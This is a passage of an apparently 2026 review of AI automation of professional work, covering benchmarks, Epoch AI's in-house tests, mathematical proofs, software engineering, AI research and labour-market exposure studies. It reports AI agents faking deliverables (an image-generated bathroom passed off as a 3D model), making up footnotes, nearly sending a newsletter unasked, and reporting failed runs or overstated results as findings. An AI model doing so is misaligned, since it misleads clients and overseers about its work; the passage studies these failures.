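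Mazeika and colleagues first tried marking each project against a list of criteria. They found that work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, so evaluators now judge each project as a whole. The researchers report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This may be weak evidence that the judgments are reliable, because nearly all the AI work was failing. Two people who each rejected a random 97% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

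In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates by July 2026 of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score amounts to about 38 of 240 projects, so given sampling error alone, its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. Developers have released several stronger models since July, so the best rate is probably higher now.

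Better models explain only part of the rise. The agents tested in July also had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives a better measure of the difference between models, because both had this set-up, although Fable 5, which costs more to run, had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950 in AI fees, because the client would also pay for five or so failures per success. The professionals charged an average of $633.

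Some of the projects failed only narrowly. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had used an image generator to make it, and its actual 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures.

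Fakes like this are one reason the Center for AI Safety still pays people to judge the work. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it to give the right overall pass rate for earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the room to catch the fake bathroom, and operating professional software is one of current agents' weakest skills.

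A model trained against this judge would probably learn to make more convincing fakes. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help developers tell whether a new version is better.

### Long projects and missing clients

On the Remote Labor Index, the models' success rates held steady or rose slightly as the projects took humans longer. That is closer to the MIT study's nearly flat curve than to METR's steep one. Fable 5 had only 38 successes, so a decline as gentle as MIT's could easily have gone undetected, but by a rough calculation, one as steep as METR's would have been visible.

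The result also weakens one explanation for the MIT curve, that the test's long tasks came with most of the work already done. The projects here were complete, and long ones were still no harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that difficulty for AI depends on many things besides length. Models couldn't transcribe music or test a game by playing it in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

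The index leaves out a lot of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require physical work, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. Leaving out back-end programming probably lowers AI's score, since programming is one of its strengths.

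The index's most important omission is contact with other people. Freelancers often have to ask what a vague request means, show the client a draft and then revise much of it. In the index, the professional who did the work supplied the brief and files afterwards, and the researchers made sure that these contained enough information to finish the project. The index is therefore a good test of whether an AI can use tools and produce finished work, but a weaker test of whether it can find out what someone wants.

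It also can't show how much AI's performance differs between professions. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, with about ten projects per category, which is too few to rank the categories by success rate. Most of the projects are in design, media or technical work, so a low score is weak evidence about law or medicine. But it counts against broad claims that AI can do remote work, because the tests left out some of the hardest parts of such work and the best model still failed at five projects out of six.

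### Epoch AI's attempts to automate itself

Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on work they know well. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an early attempt. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his own tasks, and they failed at all of them.

The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and some features were missing. The second was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress, using data Ho supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 left out graphs and even some of the survey questions. Ho sent it about 40 comments over two rounds. The revision fixed some problems and introduced others, and he concluded that it would be easier to start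 again.

The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. One agent struggled even to copy the text. Another, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

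Ho thought the website was harder than the article, but he expected AI to manage the website first. He gave even odds that it would do so by late 2027, and that it would write an acceptable article by late 2028 or early 2029. One of his reasons was that AI companies have more to gain from improving at code, because the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs and only around 350,000 writing jobs, which pay much less.

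He also didn't expect to lose his job when AI could do all three tasks. For example, staff prepare questions for Epoch's podcast. Even if Claude became better at this, Epoch would still need someone to follow the conversation and ask good follow-up questions. A task can become a bottleneck only after AI takes over the others, so nobody can be sure in advance that they have listed all the bottleneck tasks in a job. This is a problem for economic models that start from a fixed list of tasks.

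### Sixty-five per cent

In October, Epoch ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got roughly the context a new employee would, including its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Staff then marked the work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's.

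Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the work. None of the models' work was fit to use unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra's most revealing failure came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again. A more typical failure was a graphic by Fable 5.1. The model had many examples of Epoch's style to copy, but it crammed so much into the chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's designer had made a simple chart from the same assignment.

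Astra could run the experiment and Fable could draw the chart, but both failed mainly because they lacked some judgment about what the work was for. A lawyer needs the same judgment when a client's instructions and interests differ. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the assignment is clearer and mistakes are easier to see.

The 65% slightly understates progress, because Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If other employers do the same, they may automate one small task after another without managing to automate any whole job.

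The standard was also stricter than the one Epoch's employees normally face. Ho says colleagues usually give him a lot of helpful comments when he writes, while the models had to get everything right in one go. Epoch is also a specialised research group whose standards may be higher than an average office's, so a model could fail there and still be good enough for many employers. But 11 short assignments are much easier than a year of work in which one mistake affects the next decision.

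Hong's November retest included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the new leaders of Epoch's general index, but again no model met the standard.

### Agents' Last Exam

Epoch tested only the kinds of work it does itself. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers far more occupations. More than 250 industry experts helped create its more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, defined with reference to O*NET. The tasks are long pieces of professional work with verifiable results, and the benchmark leaves out physical industries.

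The benchmark's pass rate counts only tasks completed in full, while its mean score gives partial credit. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that in June the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, had a pass rate of 24.0% and a mean score of 42.8%. On the hardest of three tiers, agents passed less than 1% of tasks on average.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives later results on 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4%. The pass rate is nearly double June's 24.0%. Both versions of the test use the same measures, but some of the increase could come from changes to the tasks.

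If a passed task earns full marks, the two scores imply that GPT-5.5's failed tasks earned about 25% on average in June and that Gemini 4 Carbon's later earned about 58%. Agents used to fail most tasks badly but now often get more than halfway, so the pass rate could soon jump unless the parts they still miss are the hardest.

Differences between the leading models are small. Gemini 4 Carbon passed about 56 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about 53 each, and GPT-6 Astra about 52. With roughly two public tasks per field, these results are no better than Upwork's, which cover ten tasks per category, for identifying the occupations where models are furthest behind.

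Relying on verifiable results makes the benchmark cheaper to mark and the marking more consistent, but it leaves untested some of the judgment that models lacked at Epoch. A program can check whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but it would have trouble detecting that a researcher had mistaken a badly chosen setting for a discovery. This may partly explain why models have a respectable pass rate on this benchmark and still turn in work that Epoch would send back.

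### Uneven results within the hardest fields

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and software engineering. It shows that the best model overall may be poor at one of the most heavily trained skills. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November with 19.3%, but they call it bad at software engineering. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology but sixth overall, with 10.1%.

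Some of that spread has little to do with ability. Kan and colleagues think Neon probably led in biology because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more biology tasks for safety reasons. Marking also differs between fields. In law and finance, a model normally gets no credit unless it completes the whole task, and these tasks are so hard that the researchers used partial marks in a second ranking to tell the models apart. A lower score in law than in another field might therefore reflect stricter marking more than weaker skill. The changes in ranking are more informative because all the models faced the same tasks, but with only about 19 tasks per field, some of those changes will be due to chance.

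### One model across several tests

GPT-6 Astra took several of these tests and was also exceptionally good at mathematics, so its results test fairly directly whether the highest expert skill comes with everyday competence. The table uses Lee's figures for mathematics and software engineering. The computer-use result is from OpenAI, which reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for an earlier, lower-scoring model.

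| Work tested | GPT-6 Astra's result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Epoch Capabilities Index) | 170 | A record at the time, relative to other models |
| Software engineering (same index) | 164 | Three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% | Score on tasks done through the screen |
| Long professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam v1.1) | 42.6% | Tasks completed in full |
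| Epoch's own office work | 65% | Share of criteria met, with no work fit to use unchanged |

Astra came out after the Remote Labor Index results of July, so it has no score there. The rows also use different scales, so 72.6% at operating a computer can't be compared directly with 65% at office work. Readers can instead compare each result with the level a user would need. In mathematics, Astra outperformed every earlier model when AI was producing new results that mathematicians had sought for decades, but in office work it couldn't reliably run a small experiment that a junior researcher should get right.

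This is strong evidence against inferring a high level in every skill from a peak in one, because Astra's mathematical ability would have been a misleading guide to how well it could do Epoch's work. It is weaker evidence against the signal claim, which is about mastering a whole profession. Solving hard problems is only one part of a mathematician's job, and an AI that could also choose research directions, supervise students and notice its own bad experiments might well do better at Epoch.

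The joint-arrival claim depends more on why the models fail than on how often. Several of the failures seem to come from one weakness: models are bad at judging their own work as a client or colleague would. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents overrated what they had produced, and that adding an AI critic improved the results. Astra's mistaken finding and Fable's cluttered chart also fit this pattern. If this weakness holds AI back across the professions, fixing it should help in all of them, which favours joint arrival.

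However, stricter self-review wouldn't give an agent skills it lacks, such as modeling better prongs for a ring or hearing the notes in a recording it has to transcribe. One reader, commenting on Hong and colleagues' article, cites a breakdown of earlier failures on the Remote Labor Index in which 45.6% involved work below professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. Better checking should catch most incomplete files, but poor quality could have a different cause in each field.

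The Center for AI Safety's published examples give a little support to both views. Newer models did better at jewellery, animation and architecture, as one would expect if a single growing ability helped with all three. But the client would not have accepted even Fable 5's work in any of them.

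## Software engineering, mathematics and AI research in practice

Even the most realistic tests cover a few weeks of work at most. To see how AI does in a profession over a longer period, we can look at mathematics, software engineering and AI research, the three where it has advanced furthest in practice. These fields are favourable to AI because a computer can check much of the work, and AI companies employ many people who know what good work looks like. If people still do an important part of the job in these fields, AI probably hasn't taken over the equivalent part of law or medicine.

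### Proving theorems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. A year later, AI began to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

| Announced in 2026 | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false | Claude Fable 5 |
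| August | The six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | Claude |
| September | Smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time (the Navier–Stokes problem) | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| October | 372 families of results across mathematics | The same unreleased model |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Claude |
| December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | OpenAI model |

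Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the July result with Claude, which was working on it during the World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the fluid question had been open for about 90 years. The December result concerns spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere in topology but differ from it in smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that the papers show there are infinitely many.

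Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An AI-written proof that passes this check can still prove the wrong theorem, for example by defining a term in a way that makes the statement easy to prove. To guard against this for the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities took the statement from Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. They used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files himself and ran a second checker over the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems.

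OpenAI's October release shows how routine this has become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, nearly all from a single prompt to a single agent. If each of the 372 families of results answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. The average result took computing power equivalent to only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. No mathematician has made progress on hundreds of open problems nearly that fast. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out.

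So if mastering a profession means solving its hardest problems, AI has now mastered mathematics at least as well as the best people have.

### Choosing, explaining and teaching

Many mathematicians reply that the goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, not solving problems. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they nearly always needed new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. Sceptics make much the same argument about the bar exam, that an achievement which is a good sign of other abilities in people can be a bad sign of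 them in machines.

Choosing questions is one of those other abilities, and people chose nearly all the problems in the table. The closest thing to an exception came in August. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, after the first run failed, to "believe in yourself". Claude still didn't prove it, but after a day and a half with about 60 subagents it had improved a known bound related to the hypothesis. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product and says Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

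Claude could therefore recognize that a result nobody had asked for was worth publishing. That is a small part of choosing questions, though, and improving a known bound is a standard kind of result. Posing a question that turns out to matter twenty years later is harder. The results of 2026 are little evidence of whether AI can do this, because people have agreed for decades that the famous problems are worth solving.

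AI's explanations of its own proofs have been poor. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page paper on fluids. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the nearly 100-page paper on the six-dimensional sphere, which Alpöge wrote using Claude, was "so poorly written". For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge published no conventional paper but released 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* is probably more than people have ever written.

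Rubinstein has been writing a guide to that proof for human readers, with help from Claude and other models. The first version had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 assumptions stated in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader can therefore be certain that the hypothesis is true and still be unable to understand why.

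This is only weak evidence that AI can't explain mathematics. According to the declaration, companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up, so the papers may be bad partly because they were written quickly. Law professors preferred AI's explanations of contract law to their colleagues', but that was familiar material. Explaining a new proof requires first working out which of its ideas matter, and a proof checker can't reward a model for doing that well.

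Some mathematicians think the medallists' standard of understanding is too fixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. That is a good answer to the worry that AI's proofs aren't real mathematics, but it also implies that people would still have a great deal of work to do.

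Some of that work consists of deciding how to organise the subject. Enthusiasts now want AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the idea in principle and agree that AI is remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a badly run effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than just waste resources. As proofs become easier to produce, such judgments become the bottleneck tasks.

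Most academic mathematicians are also paid partly to teach, so universities would still need them even if no open problems were left. The declaration describes choosing problems that develop students' skills, which may mean giving a student a problem the supervisor could solve in an afternoon. None of the year's results tests whether AI could guide someone through a doctorate. AI has mastered mathematics in the sense of passing its exams and solving its hardest problems, but nobody has shown that it can do a representative sample of a mathematician's tasks, or the whole job over several years.

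### General models or mathematical specialists

The systems that did this mathematics can also do other work, so they aren't much like chess computers. Claude Fable 5, which found the counterexample in July, also had 15.8% of its freelance projects accepted on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra, which turned OpenAI's fluid proof into Lean code in 17 hours, also writes software and runs experiments at Epoch AI, though not very reliably.

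Less is known about the OpenAI model that found the fluid proof. OpenAI calls it an "internal frontier model" and does not say whether its training favoured mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, training began on 28 August. The model had found the fluid proof by 5 September and had solved more than 100 other long-standing open problems by 21 September. A week is very little time to train a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI probably started from an existing one, and it could have spent that time training it mainly on proofs. OpenAI plans to release the model, so others may soon be able to test how well it does outside mathematics.

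Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. The proof is weaker evidence of general capability than its fame suggests, because mathematics suits verifiable rewards better than almost any other field, and a company could have reached this point without making its models much better at law. But the model that produced the proof can also do many other things, so the proof is better evidence than Deep Blue's victory was.

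### Software engineering

AI has done well in programming contests and on samples of real software tasks. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set for the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which no human team managed. In METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra can complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that is a poor measure of how much of software engineering it has mastered. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for half a century, and programmers moved on to deciding what the compiler should translate. AI makes many more decisions than a compiler does, but in both cases the number of lines written doesn't show who decided what to build or who noticed mistakes.

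Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that, according to Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute. How much work this leaves for people depends on how much they do on each change. Suppose 100 changes used to take an engineer five hours each. If 88 of them now take an hour each and the other 12 take no time, the engineers' work has fallen by 82%, from 500 hours to 88. If the 88 take four hours each, it has fallen by only 30%.

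Engineers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks in projects that 16 programmers knew well. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is probably still a good reason to be careful with surveys of how much time AI saves.

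The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2026 that software engineering will persist as a profession. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which sets out their general view, compares AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over most manual tasks, and factory workers moved to monitoring them, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They note that anyone who has hired a contractor to build software knows that specifying what they want is a surprisingly large part of the effort.

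DeepMind's 88% fits that prediction well, and so does the history of weaving. The economist James Bessen has calculated that machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold in much greater quantities. Demand for software could grow similarly. Companies have long lists of programs they would like but can't afford, and most small businesses have never commissioned any.

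Textile employment did eventually fall, once people had about as much cloth as they wanted and productivity kept rising. But the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor starts with a more important difference: AI, unlike a loom, might learn to supervise the work. Specifying a program and checking that it works are cognitive tasks too, and AI is improving at both. One model can already review another's code, and a model that generated good questions for customers would take over some of the specification. If AI learns to supervise, growing demand for software will increase demand for AI supervisors, and the number of human supervisors could fall even while the industry booms.

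Which side is right depends on how fast the human work on each change is shrinking. DeepMind could help most by publishing the hours its engineers spend on each change, year by year. A fall from four hours to one would support the reply, even if people were still involved in 88% of changes. If the hours had stopped falling while the models kept improving, engineers would probably be contributing something that better models don't provide.

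### Why AI research might be different

Most professions can be automated without much effect on the others. AI research may be an exception, because its product is better AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make. In the modern version of this argument, the system only has to be good at AI research. A company could then run thousands of copies, which might discover how to make models that learn on the job or judge their own work, and those models would take over law and accounting.

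If this is right, automating AI research would be a strong signal even if the system that did it were fairly narrow, because it would lead to the automation of the other professions. It would also support the joint-arrival claim, with a delay for work that can't be hurried, such as collecting data on how court cases turn out. Several forecasts of AI's future rely on this argument.

The main objection is that AI researchers need scarce chips as well as ideas. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on coding and analysis and 60% waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.6. Better judgment about which experiments to run could reduce the waiting, but models have been weakest at this kind of judgment.

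### Tests of automated AI research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave two models a problem for which human researchers had recently invented a training method. The models had never seen that method, and Epoch let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

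Claude Fable 5 had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that summer. Although mathematics and AI research are closely related, its success on that famous problem would have been a very misleading guide to how well it would do in AI research. A counterexample is easy to check once found, whereas testing a training method requires experiments that cost money and give noisy results.

The test set a high bar, however. Most training methods that people try fail, and Epoch chose one that had worked, so a typical human researcher given the same problem and budget might not have matched it either. Epoch also tried two newer models, but these had already been exposed to the method, so the test couldn't show whether they could have invented it. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so inventing the method wasn't the only difficulty.

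*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have judged the results harshly because they already had their own answers. Still, as in GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment at Epoch, the agents could carry out the research without being able to tell whether it was any good.

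If the models in an automated laboratory exaggerate their findings, the next round of research starts from false results, and running a thousand copies produces more of them. Mathematicians can catch errors with a proof checker, but an error in a claim about a training method may go unnoticed until someone pays to test the method at full scale.

### Signs of faster progress

Some evidence from inside the companies suggests that research is speeding up anyway. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual relationship between loss and computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

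The change in the loss curve is large and hard to explain if AI research has carried on as before. But more chips, better data, human ideas and AI's contributions can all lower the loss, and the curve looks the same in each case. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours. That could speed up human researchers considerably without amounting to automated research.

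Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its own development. In October the company reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that using AI to help build newer models was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

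Both statements could be true. A steady rate of progress doesn't show that AI has contributed nothing, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. DeepMind's progress might have slowed without AI's help. But in that case AI has so far only kept research at its old pace, which is much less than an argument like Good's requires.

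The evidence suggests that AI has sped up the engineering side of AI research and that people still supply most of the judgment. This evidence is much stronger for models from the middle of the year than for the unreleased ones companies use now.

### What companies choose to disclose

Nearly everything known about AI's use in these professions comes from companies that sell it, and they have a reason to announce successes. In September, OpenAI had its model attempt all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open, along with a few others, and announced a solution to one. The failure rate is public only because OpenAI mentioned what it had tried. When companies announce only their successes, outsiders can overestimate how reliable AI is. They can also underestimate the most it can do, because companies keep their strongest models private, sometimes for months.

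Reports of slow progress deserve some suspicion too. A company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer the public to think that AI isn't yet building itself, while one raising money may prefer the opposite. DeepMind's 88% figure is probably accurate, but the company chose to count code changes rather than hours.

This problem affects mathematics too. Anyone can run Lean to verify a theorem, but that doesn't show who had the ideas. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Another expert with the same model might have proved nothing, and the 17 million lines of code don't show how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge's guidance.

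The fluid problem shows how much this can matter. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI acknowledges that it launched its agents after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster says that OpenAI told him its model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether it had trained on his sessions.

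If the model started only from the problem's statement, it did in 88 hours what experts had failed to do for decades. Even a rumour that the problem could be solved would have helped a little, by making it worth persisting. If the training data included a year of experts' drafts, the achievement would be much smaller, though the proof would be just as correct.

Constantin reports that an independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing hard problems on private models. OpenAI has published part of what the group asked for, including average computing costs, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The number attempted is especially valuable because it lets readers calculate a success rate. No AI company publishes similar data on its own software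 engineering, such as how many projects it handed entirely to agents and how many of those its engineers had to step in to fix.

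## Task exposure studies and labour-market data

AI companies publish little about how much human work AI replaces in their own offices, but economists have tried to measure AI's effects on the whole economy. Some estimate which occupations AI could affect. Others look for effects that have already appeared in employment, hiring and pay.

### How the list of threatened jobs changed

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for that work. Researchers usually take O*NET's list of tasks for each occupation, have people or a language model rate every task, and combine the ratings into a score.

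The most famous forerunner of these studies rated whole occupations. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, asked machine learning researchers which of 70 occupations machines could fully automate. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict the answers from nine O*NET measures of things they thought machines were bad at, including originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. They applied the model to 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

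*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, examines the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. According to Brookings, a think tank, the paper estimates that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see more than half affected.

| Occupation | Chance of full automation (Frey and Osborne, 2013) | Share of tasks exposed, as rated by people (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) |
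|---|---|---|
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 0% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82% |
| Survey researchers | 23% | 84% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 81% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 83% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order of the occupations can be compared, and for these occupations it almost reversed. (Some others, such as tax preparers, scored high both times.) Frey and Osborne had treated originality as an obstacle to automation, but ten years later the most capable AI systems were ones that wrote. An exposure score depends heavily on the technology the raters have in mind, so it is a poor guide to the order in which AI will master the professions, let alone how many years apart.

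### Working out one score

Eloundou and colleagues give a task full weight if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, half weight if that would require extra software built on the model, and no weight otherwise. The table applies their rule to an invented lawyer with eight tasks.

| Task | What would halve the time? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Draft contracts | Model alone | 1 |
| Summarise documents | Model alone | 1 |
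| Explain options to clients in writing | Model alone | 1 |
| Search for precedents | Model with extra software | 0.5 |
| Check thousands of files for evidence | Model with extra software | 0.5 |
| Interview clients | Neither | 0 |
| Question witnesses | Neither | 0 |
| Negotiate settlements | Neither | 0 |

The weights add up to 4, so the lawyer's exposure is 4/8, or 50%. Some researchers count only the tasks that need no extra software, which gives 37.5%, and others give the software tasks full weight, which gives 62.5%. So two studies can report very different exposure for the same job even if they classify every task the same way.

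A score of 50% also doesn't mean that AI could do half the lawyer's work. If all eight tasks took equally long, halving the time for five of them would save 31% of her hours. If the other three (interviews, witnesses and negotiation) took up 60% of her week, the same change would save only 20%.

The exposure score also doesn't show whether the remaining tasks are bottleneck tasks. In a March report on the labour market, Anthropic (2026) uses teachers as an example, since AI can help with homework but can't manage a classroom. A school needs someone in the room however exposed the paperwork is, so people can keep a high-exposure job longer than a low-exposure one.

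### Twenty years of ordinary automation

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) checked whether the widely predicted automation revolution had begun. They reasoned that a new kind of automation should change which kinds of jobs become automated. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019, along with O*NET's descriptions of those jobs.

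Pay, employment and ratings of vulnerability to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The 25 most useful O*NET features accounted for about 55%, and adding the other measures to them explained little more. According to Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Automation*, the best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which is much more typical of factories than law firms. The best predictors didn't change over the twenty years studied, and increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.

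The reported level of automation didn't change significantly either, although experts' standards may have drifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019, which would hide a real increase. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a separate check with a similar result. It found little sign that job losses were accelerating in occupations that writers on automation had named as threatened.

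All these data predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what language models have done, but they do show that confident forecasts of mass automation were premature by at least several years. If applying Scholl and Hanson's method to newer data showed that the amount of writing in a job had replaced the speed of equipment as the best predictor of automation, that would be good evidence that a different kind of automation had started.

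### What people use AI for

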